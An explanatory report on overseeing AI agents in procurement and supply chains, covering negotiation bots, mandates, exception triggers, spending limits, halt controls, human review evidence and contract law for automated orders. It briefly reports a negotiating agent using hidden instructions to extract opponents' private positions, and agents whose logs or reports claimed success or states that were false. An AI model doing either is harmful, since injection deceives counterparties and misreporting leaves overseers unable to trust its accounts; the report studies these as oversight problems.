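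Supplier negotiation is the best-documented use of campaigns. Pactum, which sells negotiating software, defines a campaign as one goal, such as longer payment terms, that its agents pursue with many suppliers at once. The customer sets limits on the terms before the software contacts any supplier. If a supplier agrees to terms within those limits, the contract goes straight to electronic signature, according to Pactum's *The Procurement Campaign That Gets You Better Commercial Terms* (2026). Terms outside the limits go to a person.

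Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about 20 percent of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation. Hiring buyers to negotiate with these suppliers would have cost more than it saved. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Harvard Business Review, 2022) describes a three-month trial of Pactum's negotiation chatbot that Walmart's Canadian business began in January 2021. Michael DeWitt, who co-wrote the article, led the project at Walmart.

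Staff made most of the decisions before the first message. Five buyers helped choose from already approved suppliers and limited the trial to equipment and services for Walmart's own use, such as shopping carts. Walmart's lawyers checked the script and the resulting contract. The company also had to decide exactly what it would give up for each improvement. For example, if a supplier agreed to wait 45 days for payment instead of 10, Walmart might offer 60 days' notice before ending the contract, which it could previously end immediately.

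After launch, "the buyer steps out of the process", in the words of MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*.

Walmart invited about 100 suppliers and 89 took part. The chatbot reached agreement with 64 percent of them, compared with the 20 percent Walmart had estimated it needed to make the trial pay. Negotiations took 11 days on average and saved 1.5 percent of the spending involved. After Walmart extended the system to three more countries, the agreement rate rose to 68 percent and savings rose to 3 percent.

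The trial shows that many small suppliers will make a deal with software. It is weaker evidence about savings, because Walmart chose suppliers whose terms had clear room for improvement and the article mentions no comparison group of similar suppliers. Other accounts give different figures. *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions* (Kahn, 2021) reports that Pactum's chief executive claimed gains of 2.8 to 6.8 percent per deal, while MIT Sloan Management Review puts Walmart's average savings at 7 to 10 percent. The figures may cover different deals or count different benefits.

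Supplier satisfaction is also uncertain. Pactum says 82 percent of suppliers in a Walmart campaign preferred its software to a human negotiator, but doesn't say how many answered. After the Canadian trial, 83 percent liked being able to make a counteroffer, but Harvard Business Review reports on interviews only with suppliers who had reached a deal.

Pactum's *Capture savings your team could never reach* reports more than $21 million in discounts from more than 50,000 negotiations, a modest average of roughly $420 each. Much of the benefit may come from paying suppliers later. Pactum calculates that paying ten days later on $1 billion of purchases frees about $27 million in cash. The buyer still has to pay that money, so its gain is the interest, about $1.4 million a year at 5 percent, and the suppliers have to manage without the cash.

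These results may not carry over to newer agents. Walmart's chatbot followed structured scripts, and MIT Sloan Management Review calls the outcomes of such tools deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same result. A language model that writes its own offers can produce different ones from the same inputs.

Companies also use similar tools with different amounts of oversight. According to *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025), Walmart lets software settle restocking terms for common, low-margin goods without human approval, while at Maersk, the shipping company, an expert approves every final agreement after the software has negotiated it.

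### What a mandate has to contain

Someone who approves a campaign is really approving its mandate, and an error in the mandate affects every supplier. If a manager enters a maximum price of $32 instead of $23, the software may overpay hundreds of times without breaking a rule. A usable mandate should contain at least seven things:

- **The goal**, including what the system may trade for it. "Reduce cost" is too vague unless it also gives the price of a late delivery.
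- **The eligible suppliers**, usually a list of those the company has already approved.
- **The price range** for each item or service.
- **The total budget** for all actions together.
- **The period**, with an end date. Pactum lets customers contact suppliers who declined again with one click, so the mandate should also say whether that needs a new approval.
- **The stop conditions**, which pause the campaign even if it is within budget.
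- **Who may change it.** The agent should not be able to edit its own limits.

The price range should stay outside the language model as far as possible. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that in a negotiating competition MIT researchers ran between AI agents, one of the strongest agents tricked its opponents into revealing their private positions with hidden instructions. A supplier's agent could try the same trick to learn a buyer's maximum price. Ordinary software can store the maximum and reject any offer above it, though a supplier who makes enough offers may still work it out.

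A mandate can also specify how the agent should negotiate. Herold, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Brave new procurement deals*, had students and professional negotiators play suppliers against a ChatGPT-based buyer. A competitive chatbot won bigger discounts and better payment terms than a collaborative one and finished sooner, but suppliers trusted it less and were less willing to deal with it again. A manager who judges the campaign by its savings would choose the competitive version and might not notice the damage to supplier relationships until suppliers were scarce.

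### Which cases should go to a person?

Exceptions need a trigger, and each common one misses something important.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| High value | A single large commitment | Many small commitments |
| Novelty | A new supplier or an unusual quantity | An old error that now looks normal |
| Low confidence | A vague message that the model can't interpret | A confident mistake |
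| Disagreement between agents | An error that only one agent makes | An error in data or a model that they share |
| Irreversibility | A final payment or a departing truck | Harm from steps that are each easy to undo |

A novelty trigger would catch the order for 1,000 packs of printer cartridges described earlier, because the usual order was 84. SupplyChainBrain's *How Supply Chains Can Responsibly Implement Agentic AI at Scale* recommends starting with this kind of trigger, which flags any result outside the expected range.

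The model's own confidence is the least reliable of the five checks. Li's agents usually reported success even when they had duplicated an action. Low confidence is still a good reason to ask a person, but the other checks should apply however confident the agent is.

A company can run a second model on the same data and alert staff when the two models' results differ widely. SupplyChainBrain suggests using an older version of the main model. A model from another developer, or a simple formula, would probably share fewer of the main model's mistakes.

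Requiring a person to approve every irreversible action would cover a large share of supply chain work, even though irreversibility seems the most natural trigger for approval. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) would require the owner's fresh approval for every payment and external message. A purchase order is an external message, so applying this rule literally would bring back step-by-step approval. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions were irreversible, according to Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents*, but nearly half of the activity it studied was software engineering, so the figure may not hold for supply chains. For purchasing, a better trigger is the cost of cancelling. For example, a person could approve any commitment that would cost more than $10,000 to undo.

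The company also has to decide who or what can filter exceptions. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes a design in which an agent that needs human help sends a request to the orchestrator, which decides whether to pass it on. This can prevent duplicate questions, but if the orchestrator misjudges a problem, it could keep anyone from seeing it. It is safer to let the orchestrator add exceptions but not remove those that a fixed rule requires.

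Finally, the agent has to refer the case to a person while that person still has a choice. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks about an irreversible action it has already taken.

### How many people does this take?

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions on a normal day, sends 2 percent of them to people, and each takes six minutes to review:

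10,000 × 0.02 × 6 minutes = 1,200 minutes = 20 hours

If one person can do six hours of careful review a day, the company needs four people. Reviewing all 10,000 decisions the same way would take 1,000 hours and 167 people, or 14 people if each review took only 30 seconds.

The hours needed depend heavily on how many decisions the triggers flag. Each extra percentage point of exceptions adds 10 hours a day, so five triggers that each flag a different 1 percent of decisions would need 50 hours. Auditing 100 of the other 9,800 decisions at six minutes each would add another 10 hours.

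Exceptions also arrive when nobody is at work. The mandate should specify how long a case may wait, who gets it next and what the system does meanwhile. Stopping all work until someone answers is safe but expensive. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes holding only the steps that depend on the unanswered question and checking them against current data before they go ahead. If a buyer is reviewing the plant's purchase order, the system could still book a truck with free cancellation. Once the buyer approves the order, the system should check that the supplier's price and delivery date haven't changed.

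### Why limits on each action fail

Suppose every order above $10,000 needs approval, and an agent places 400 orders of $9,500. The company has committed

400 × $9,500 = $3.8 million

without a single exception. The agent doesn't have to be evading the rule. It might be ordering little and often, or 40 agents might each be placing ten reasonable orders.

A cumulative limit prevents this by capping total commitments, and it needs to cover every agent in the campaign. With a limit of $250,000, the software would allow 26 of these orders, worth $247,000, and block the next. The software should count an order as soon as an agent tries to send it, because invoices arrive weeks later and two agents could otherwise spend the same remaining money. An alert at 70 percent of the limit gives someone time to check whether the spending makes sense before the software starts blocking orders.

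A rate limit controls how fast the agent places orders instead of how many it places in total. At 40 orders an hour, the agent could place all 400 in 10 hours, possibly overnight. At eight an hour, it would need 50 hours, so staff would have a chance to notice. Rate limits, limits on total orders and spending caps can all block necessary orders in a real surge.

Delayed release gives people time to object to an action. For example, the software prepares a purchase order but waits two hours before sending it. If nobody responds, the order goes out, whereas an order that needs approval would stay unsent. Delayed release suits orders that are probably correct and too urgent to be held up by a missed message, but it offers no protection if nobody checks the queue.

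### Giving a system more authority in stages

A company can start with tight limits and loosen them as results come in. Walmart started with small suppliers and equipment for its own stores, then added some medium-sized suppliers, transport rates and some goods for resale. SupplyChainBrain similarly recommends expanding the information a model uses in stages, with an accuracy target to meet before each expansion.

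Checking whether a system meets its target error rate takes a large enough sample of decisions. If the system makes no errors in n independent decisions, we can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. So 300 orders without an error show that the rate is probably below 1 percent, and showing that it is probably below 0.1 percent takes 3,000. The orders must also resemble the ones the system will handle next, so 3,000 routine purchases are little evidence of how it would respond to a fire at a supplier's factory.

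To choose the starting level, a company could adapt a test that Feng and colleagues propose. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses the target, a person approves or rejects its actions in the next round, and gives more advice in later rounds if necessary. The result is the least human involvement the agent needs to meet the target.

Feng and colleagues also propose certificates that cap an agent's autonomy and need renewing when its model, tools or working environment changes. The same rule makes sense inside a company. A new model may be better on average but negotiate or order differently, so it should have to qualify again for the old model's authority. The company also needs a rule for reducing authority, such as moving an agent back one stage after any unexplained order above a set value.

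### Halting a campaign

The halt control should work outside the agents, by blocking their access to purchasing and booking software. A message telling an agent to stop is less reliable because the agent has to read it and comply. After a halt, staff cancel orders waiting for release, find out what happened to requests in progress, and list the remaining commitments.

Shutting everything down can make matters worse. If the plant's system stops after buying 3,000 parts but before booking a truck, the parts stay at the supplier. The halt should therefore block new commitments but let the software keep reading confirmations and tracking shipments, while staff or a fixed reorder rule takes over the remaining work.

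Halting the agent can't undo an order that a supplier has accepted, recall a truck that has left or take back a price that the agent has revealed. It also leaves open any offers that suppliers haven't yet accepted. A negotiating chatbot can run 2,000 conversations at once, according to Harvard Business Review, so up to 2,000 suppliers could still hold an offer they might accept. The company needs a withdrawal message ready, and each offer should carry a short expiry date.

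Staff should practise the halt and time it. Suppose they need 30 minutes to notice a problem and another 15 to stop the orders. At 40 orders an hour and $9,500 each, the system would commit $285,000 in those 45 minutes. With the limit of eight orders an hour, it would commit $57,000. The Singapore regulator IMDA recommends regular audits of whether human oversight still works, and a timed drill would be a useful part of those audits.

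### A mandate for the late shipment

The plant needs 4,000 parts to cover days 7 to 14. If the usual price is $20 a part, its mandate might look like this:

| Term | Wording |
|---|---|
| Goal | Keep the line running from day 7 to day 14 at the lowest extra cost. Count a stopped day as $40,000 and a two-day delay to customers as $800. |
| Permitted actions | Buy this part, book freight for it, and run another product on days 7 and 8. |
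| Eligible suppliers | The original supplier and the approved second supplier. |
| Price range | Up to $23.50 a part, and up to $7 a part for air freight. |
| Quantity | No more than 4,000 parts in total, flown in or bought. |
| Total budget | $100,000 in new commitments, with an alert at $70,000. |
| Rate | No more than four orders or bookings a day. |
| Period | New commitments until the end of day 5. Tracking until the late shipment arrives. |
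| Delayed release | Hold each purchase order for two hours. The buyer on duty can cancel it. |
| Exceptions | Send anything outside these limits to the buyer, then to the plant manager after two hours. Make no commitment that depends on the answer. |
| Stop conditions | A stock count more than 100 parts from the record, a new date from the original supplier, or a possible duplicate order. |
| Changes | The plant manager may change the budget, and the head of procurement may add suppliers. A new model or tool suspends the mandate. |
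| Halt | The buyer or plant manager may block new commitments at any time. Staff then take over bookings. |

The $800 figure settles the disagreement over customer delays, which a vague instruction would leave the model to resolve. At that price, changing the production schedule and buying 3,000 parts costs $14,800, slightly less than the $15,000 for flying in 1,000 parts and buying the rest.

The quantity limit prevents an error that the budget would allow. Flying in 4,000 parts would cost $24,000 in freight, and buying 3,000 more would cost $69,000. The total of $93,000 is within the budget, but the plant would receive 7,000 parts to cover a shortage of 4,000.

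All of this depends on the plant really having 3,000 parts on day 1. If it has only 2,500, the line will stop on day 6 even if the system follows every term of the mandate. Someone should count the parts before the plant manager approves the mandate.

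## Can people overseeing at that level catch the failures that matter?

People who handle exceptions can usually deal with a problem once they are alerted to it, but they often miss errors that look normal. When they step in, they sometimes make a good automated decision worse.

The case for exception-level oversight is that managers have limited attention. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Goodwin and Fildes describe a drug company whose 17 forecast review meetings a month took about 80 hours of managers' time. At a retailer, four forecasters had more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week and changed only about 8 percent of them. In the Fuqua School of Business' *The Rise of Supply Chains That Adapt*, Duke professor Jeannette Song expects staff to move towards "supervision, exception handling, and judgment". Exception-level oversight makes sense if companies can tell which decisions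 people improve.

### When does overriding the software help?

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) measured how overrides affected profit at a car-parts retailer. Software recommended products to remove from particular stores, and merchants could override it by keeping them. For each of about 4,400 products, the retailer followed the software's recommendation in a random 15 percent of the stores and the merchants' decisions in the rest.

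The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent. The merchants did better than the software with products whose sales were still growing, but worse with mature and declining ones. A new product has little sales history for software to use, so a merchant's knowledge is probably more useful there.

A later experiment at a spare-parts chain found that profitability was 4.92 percent higher when merchants could change the forecast that went into the inventory software than with full automation (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*). The software still did the final calculation. The two experiments covered different decisions, but together they suggest that people do more good by adding information than by overruling the software's result.

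Kesavan and colleagues ranked 17,476 products by the previous year's gross margin and found that the top 20 percent accounted for about 97 percent of the gain. Changing the forecasts reduced profit in some of the lower-margin groups, yet merchants did so for about 80 percent of established products, whether the margin was high or low. On these estimates, reviewing only the top 30 percent would have increased the total gain by about 7 percent, with less than a third of the work.

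A simple formula explains why a well-informed merchant can still do harm. If ε is the error in the software's forecast and η is the merchant's change, the variance of the new error is

Var(ε + η) = Var(ε) + Var(η) + 2 Cov(ε, η)

If a merchant has no useful information, the last term is zero and the changes only add variation. The forecast improves when merchants lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low often enough to outweigh the variation they add. At this retailer, the merchants' changes added about 2,360 to the variance, but the last term subtracted about 4,130.

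Planners seem to be better at lowering forecasts than raising them. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, compared 66,068 software forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer with the final forecasts and actual demand. Staff had changed 19 percent of the forecasts, with these effects on the average percentage error:

| Change | Error before | Error after |
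|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers raised the forecast | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Manufacturers lowered it | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Retailer raised it | 32.1% | 64.9% |
| Retailer lowered it | 40.9% | 28.5% |

About half of the retailer's increases were in the wrong direction, because demand turned out lower than the software had forecast. Its smaller increases were in the right direction only 36 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for larger ones. The manufacturers' median error fell slightly after increases, so a minority of badly exaggerated increases caused much of the loss in accuracy.

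*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009) found that planners' large changes to forecasts tended to help, while small ones often did harm. A planner who knows about a coming promotion has reason to make a large change, but small changes may be little more than tinkering. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. It found that changes typically helped for only just over half of products, and it found little evidence that forecasters made good use of information the software lacked.

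This optimism could be a problem when agents over-order after a storm warning, because a planner who also expects high demand may approve the extra stock.

Some overrides reveal factors that the software leaves out. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2010) covers 19,417 product-store combinations at five supermarkets. Store managers kept moving automated orders from busy days to quieter ones. The software hadn't accounted for the work of unpacking deliveries or the extra sales from fuller shelves. The researchers then built a rule based on the managers' changes, which spread the work more evenly than the managers did, with similar stock levels. A company that sees the same override every week should consider changing the software instead of having people keep correcting it.

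### What happens when people supervise AI agents?

The software in these field studies followed fixed methods, and there is much less evidence about people supervising AI agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) point out in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that most research on overseeing AI either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual.

The classroom experiment by Baek and colleagues is the closest test for supply chains. Participants who read a language model's advice and then decided every order scored 0.534, compared with 0.482 for the model alone. When the model placed the orders and participants could guide it only every four periods, the score was 0.464, no better than the model alone. Participants who decided every order helped partly by noticing that some orders had never arrived, which the model sometimes missed.

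This is evidence against supervising only at the campaign level, though more frequent or better-structured guidance might have worked better. It is weaker evidence about handling exceptions, because the participants gave guidance on a schedule rather than when something went wrong. An alarm for overdue deliveries could direct people to the missing orders without making them review the rest.

People do much better when an automatic check signals the error by failing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent on short programming tasks. They readily noticed errors that made an automatic check fail, but fixed only 28 of 71 errors that passed it. They did some extra checking in 65 of those 71 cases, but many of their checks could not have revealed the error.

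### Errors that raise no exception

An agent can make a mistake that stays within every limit, in which case nobody sees it. The usual answer is to audit a random sample of the decisions that raised no exception. If a share p of them are wrong, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an error affects 1 decision in 1,000, the chance of finding at least one case reaches 95 percent after about 3,000 audits, the same number as in the earlier test of a new system. A company that audits 100 of its 9,800 unflagged decisions a day would need 30 days to do that many. By then the system would have made about 294 of these errors.

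Even this assumes that the auditor recognises the error. If auditors caught only 39 percent of the errors they reviewed, as Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did, the company would need about 7,600 audits, which would take 76 days.

Targeted audits can find some errors much faster. Suppose half of the errors involve products that suppliers sell in packs, and these products make up 2 percent of decisions. The error rate among those decisions is then 2.5 percent, so auditing about 120 of them will probably find at least one error. But the company may guess wrong about where the errors are, so it still needs some random audits elsewhere.

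People overseeing the system can audit the records behind its decisions. Correcting a product's pack size fixes every future order for it, and counting the parts on a shelf may reveal an error that no purchase order would show.

### Reviewers trust a system that is usually right

If most exceptions turn out to be harmless, reviewers may start approving them without much thought. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls this "approval fatigue" and argues that current AI agents do little to prevent it.

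Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have checked well enough. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix a hidden error. Reviewers' vigilance may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

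A company can respond by planting known errors among the exceptions and telling reviewers which ones they missed. Some support for this comes from Dissanayake and colleagues, who showed participants their results halfway through. The share of hidden errors participants fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent, though practice may explain part of the improvement.

If each review takes six minutes, planting 10 errors a day among 200 exceptions would add an hour of reviewing. The software would also have to block the planted orders so that an error the reviewer missed didn't lead to a real purchase.

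The company should also make rejecting a decision as easy as approving it. Amazon made rejecting harder by requiring vendor managers to justify every override.

### Skills fade when only the hard cases remain

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automating routine work leaves people to take over when something goes wrong, but takes away the practice that would prepare them to do so. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same is happening with AI agents. They reviewed other research and did not test supply chain staff.

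A buyer who sees only exceptions could lose their sense of what is normal, and that sense might have stopped the oversized order for printer cartridges. Software can show past orders next to the new one, but it can't replace everything a buyer learns from regular contact with suppliers.

Skill in the work itself seems to matter more than experience with AI. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of hidden errors and beginners 17 percent, while people who had used AI agents more did no better.

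Companies can keep staff skilled by having them do some of the routine work themselves. For example, each buyer could place orders without the agent for one week every quarter. This gives up some of the time the system saves and may lead to worse orders that week. Mitchell and colleagues recommend training and rotating reviewers, but how much practice a buyer needs is still unknown.

### Exceptions arrive together

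The staffing estimate in the previous section assumed that people review 2 percent of 10,000 daily decisions. A port closure or a supplier's bankruptcy could raise that to 15 percent:

10,000 × 0.15 × 6 minutes = 9,000 minutes = 150 hours

That is 150 hours of reviewing a day instead of 20. At six hours of careful review per person, the company needs 25 reviewers but has four. If those four reviewed all 1,500 cases, they would have less than a minute for each.

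If they kept taking six minutes a case, they would finish 240 cases a day. After five days, 6,300 cases would still be waiting. Once exceptions fell back to 200 a day, the team could clear only 40 old cases a day, so the backlog would last more than 150 working days. Long before then, most of the decisions would no longer matter because the goods had arrived or the customer had gone elsewhere.

During a crisis, conditions are least like those in which the company tested the system, and agents may be overreacting to the same news. Raising the approval limits then so that fewer cases reach people would be risky.

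A better response is to group cases by cause. Suppose the 1,300 extra exceptions all come from one port closure, and staff can sort them into 50 groups that need 30 minutes each. Those groups and the 200 ordinary exceptions would take 45 hours of work a day, which would require eight people. The company could train planners and buyers from other teams to provide the extra staff, and deal first with the cases with the closest deadlines and the highest cost of waiting.

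Approving similar orders as a group also makes each mistake larger. If a manager approves air freight for 26 orders at once and the flight can't take that product, all 26 shipments will be late. Some groups will also include an order that only looks like the others. The company should therefore decide in advance what happens to cases nobody can review in time. For example, it could use the ordinary reorder rule for common products and stop new commitments for expensive ones.

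### Reviewing outside one's own field

Exceptions from a cross-functional system are harder to review because few people know all three functions. A buyer looking at the plant's late shipment can tell whether $3 extra per part is reasonable, but may not know whether the truck can arrive on day 9 or whether the factory can switch products for two days.

Expertise in one field can make people overconfident in a neighboring one. Mitchell and colleagues note that experts also rely too much on AI, especially just outside their own field, such as when experienced programmers work in an unfamiliar language.

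Reviewers often get most of their information from the system's own explanation. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, had people supervise an agent that used websites for them. In one food order, the agent's log listed three items in the cart when there were only two, and the participant believed the log. Others accepted wrong answers because the agent's process seemed "reasonable".

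Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to present an agent's explanation better with a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

Reviewers need evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as the carrier's booking confirmation. They can also use their knowledge of the physical world. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person working with a team of agents caught only 12 to 26 percent of the subagents' errors. But the person could check whether results made physical sense, while the agents tended to find problems in code and logs.

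The company can also send a case to a specialist from each function, but this takes more time. If 80 of the 200 daily exceptions need three reviewers, the workload rises from 20 to 36 hours. One person still has to check the plan as a whole.

### Which failures can people stop?

Some failures happen too fast for any reviewer to catch. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, describes how automated pricing software listed a textbook at $23 million and thousands of other products at £0.01. The low prices cost many small sellers up to £100,000. A minimum price would have blocked those sales, but a person might have noticed the error only after customers had ordered.

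| Failure | What can stop it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An unclear supplier email or unusual contract terms | People handling exceptions | The case waits for someone who can ask the supplier |
| An order that never arrives | People, after an automatic alarm | They can call the supplier and find a replacement |
| Hundreds of small orders placed overnight | A guardrail | A cumulative limit works while staff are asleep |
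| A repeated order after a lost connection | A guardrail | The receiving system can reject the second copy at once |
| A wrong stock count behind a normal-looking order | Neither | Someone has to count the stock |
| A little too much stock in every order | Neither | Each order looks reasonable and stays within the limits |
| A mandate that undervalues late deliveries | Neither | The system is doing what the company told it to do |
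| Many companies rushing to the same carrier | Neither | No single company sees the others' orders |

Random audits may not find the steady overstocking either, because an auditor who looks at a single order has no reason to object to it. The company could find it with an experiment like the car-parts retailer's. It would leave a random 5 percent of products under the old reorder rule and compare their profit, stock and missed sales with those of the products the agents manage.

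That comparison would need to run for months and cover enough products to distinguish a small loss from ordinary variation. It would also miss some effects, because products under both methods share trucks and warehouse space. A failure that happens once in five years probably wouldn't occur during the test.

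## Who is bound by what the system buys, and who answers for it?

A purchase order normally binds the company whose software sent it, even if no employee saw it. The order is usually only an offer, so the contract begins when the supplier accepts it. The company can sometimes get out of a mistaken order, but its chances depend mostly on whether the supplier should have noticed the mistake and how quickly the company objects.

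### Orders that nobody reviewed

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 1999) is a model law for US states to enact. Under section 14, two companies' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did. The official comments treat the software as a tool of whoever uses it. For example, they attribute a purchase order to the company when its computer issues the order because stock data met set conditions. Massachusetts has enacted the same rule in *Automated transactions; contracts*.

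The drafters had fixed programs in mind, but they foresaw that AI might one day learn and change its own instructions. They expected courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

The United Nations' trade law commission adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 and later published it with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The text directly covers such systems, including those that don't always behave the same way. A contract stays valid even if no person reviewed it. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, the system's action counts as the action of whoever used it for that purpose. An unexpected result doesn't change this.

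A model law has no force until a country enacts it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that, in August 2025, the European Commission was considering whether to build this one into EU law or rely on recommendations and voluntary contract terms.

The Model Law doesn't cover claims against the software vendor. If an agent malfunctions, the buyer still has to deal with its supplier. Whether the buyer can recover the loss from the vendor depends on their contract and other law.

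### 12,000 cartridges instead of 1,000

Take the company whose agent ordered 12,000 cartridges instead of 1,000 because packs and single cartridges were mixed up in the product record. The supplier has accepted the order and started production.

The US act has a provision that lets a person out of a mistake made while dealing with another party's machine, but it doesn't apply here because the buyer's own system made the mistake. The buyer could use a different provision if the two firms had agreed on a procedure for catching errors. Suppose the supplier had promised to query any order more than five times the usual size. The usual order is 84 packs and this one is for 1,000, so the query would have exposed the mistake. If the supplier skipped the query and the buyer had followed its own part of the procedure, the buyer could cancel.

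Without such a procedure, the ordinary law of mistake applies. According to RVCC's *Real Assent*, a college textbook chapter on US contract law, a contract usually stands when only one side made a mistake. The main exception is when the other side knew or should have known about the mistake. Otherwise, a careless buyer gets no relief unless the hardship would be unconscionable, which a company would struggle to argue over a $24,000 bill.

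Some courts have been more willing to grant relief. Williston's *Relief Sometimes Allowed For Unilateral Mistake In Other Cases*, part of an old treatise, describes support for cancelling a contract over one party's mistake while the contract is still unperformed and both parties can return to their original positions. That is much harder to argue once the supplier has bought materials and run its machines.

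So the buyer's best argument is that the supplier should have noticed the mistake. A supplier that has received an order for 84 packs every month has good reason to question one for 1,000, but would have little reason to if it were the customer's first order.

UNCITRAL offers countries an optional rule, Article 8, for unexpected actions. The supplier can't rely on the order if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the buyer didn't expect it. The second condition resembles the US exception, but Article 8 also requires the first. The agent did what the company's faulty record implied, so a court might decide that the company could have expected the result. The company would have a stronger case if the agent had invented the quantity.

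It is also unclear what a supplier "knew" if its own agent accepted the order. UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to judge a party's state of mind when a machine acts for it, but left the question to the courts. Since software can easily flag an order 12 times the usual size, a court might well find that the supplier should have known the order was a mistake.

If the contract stands, the buyer can still save money by cancelling early. Suppose each cartridge sells for $2 and costs the supplier $1.50 to make. Courts generally try to leave the supplier as well off as if the deal had gone ahead. If the supplier has made x cartridges when it stops, and the buyer takes those and pays for the lost profit on the rest, the buyer owes

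2x + 0.5(12,000 − x) = 6,000 + 1.5x

At 4,000 cartridges that is $12,000, half the original bill. Each additional 1,000 cartridges adds $1,500. The buyer may owe less if the supplier can sell the cartridges to someone else.

### Settling the risk in advance

Buyers and suppliers can settle this by contract without waiting for legislators. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft clauses that two firms can add to a framework agreement covering their future orders. The European Law Institute had not yet adopted the May draft.

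The draft lets the firms define an "unexpected outcome" as an action outside the limits in their contract, an action they could not reasonably have expected, or an action that departs from the settings the user chose. Under one option, the user is bound by such an outcome unless the user gives prompt notice.

The first definition would be the most useful to the cartridge buyer. If the framework agreement capped orders at 200 packs, an order for 1,000 would be an unexpected outcome, and nobody would have to argue about what was reasonable. A spending cap known only to the buyer gives much weaker protection, because the supplier can't tell that the order exceeds it.

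The supplier would want a deadline too. "Prompt" could mean within four hours if the supplier starts production the same day. Another draft clause requires each firm to promise that its software's settings match the agreed limits, so a buyer that forgot to enter the 200-pack cap could itself be in breach.

### One system with everyone's permissions

Companies guard against fraud and error through segregation of duties, in which different people request a purchase, approve it, receive the goods and pay the bill. An employee who could do all four could invent a supplier, confirm a delivery that never came and send the money to a friend.

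An AI system with authority in every function can undo this separation without anyone intending it. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that such systems can merge separate roles into one process, especially when the agents share a model. Uniqus' *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* gives an example from customer accounts, where one system identity combines duties that should be separate if it can propose, justify and post a credit.

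COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), guidance from a committee that five accounting and audit associations sponsor, says the usual segregation of duties in ERP systems remains necessary. For purchasing, a company could divide the permissions like this:

| Duty | Who or what holds the permission | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Planning agent | Send an order or add a supplier |
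| Approve | Fixed rules, and a buyer above a set amount | Change the request |
| Order | Procurement agent | Exceed the approved quantity or price |
| Receive | Warehouse staff, who count the goods | See the expected quantity before counting |
| Pay | Payment software that compares order, receipt and invoice | Change bank details |

One agent can still choose the best combination of supplier, truck and production schedule, then pass each part to an identity with permission to carry it out. Software makes these handovers in seconds, so only the human checks add much delay.

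Separating duties between agents gives no protection if an orchestrator holds all the passwords. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, recommends giving each agent its own verifiable identity, tied to a person, department or supervising agent. Each agent should get only the access its task needs, and users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have. KPMG adds that shared accounts weaken the audit trail. If three agents use one login, the log can show that someone changed a supplier's bank details but not which agent did it.

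A useful log also records the data behind each action, the model version and any approval. The agents should not be able to edit the log. COSO treats prompts and thresholds as settings that need the same control as any others. A person who can rewrite the procurement agent's instructions may have as much power over spending as someone who signs orders.

Separate permissions work better against fraud than against shared errors, because the order, receipt and invoice can still agree when all three use the same wrong pack size.

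### Does the EU require human oversight?

For ordinary purchasing, the EU's AI Act probably doesn't. Its human oversight duty, Article 14, applies only to uses that the Act classes as high-risk, and buying parts or booking freight isn't on the list. Some neighbouring tasks could qualify:

| Use | Likely to be high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Ordering parts, choosing a supplier company or booking a truck | No |
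| Assigning drivers or warehouse shifts based on workers' behaviour or personal traits | Yes |
| Monitoring and evaluating warehouse workers' performance | Yes |
| Checking the creditworthiness of a self-employed supplier | Possibly, because the Act covers credit checks on individuals |
| Acting as a safety component in road traffic or in gas, water, heating or electricity supply | Yes |
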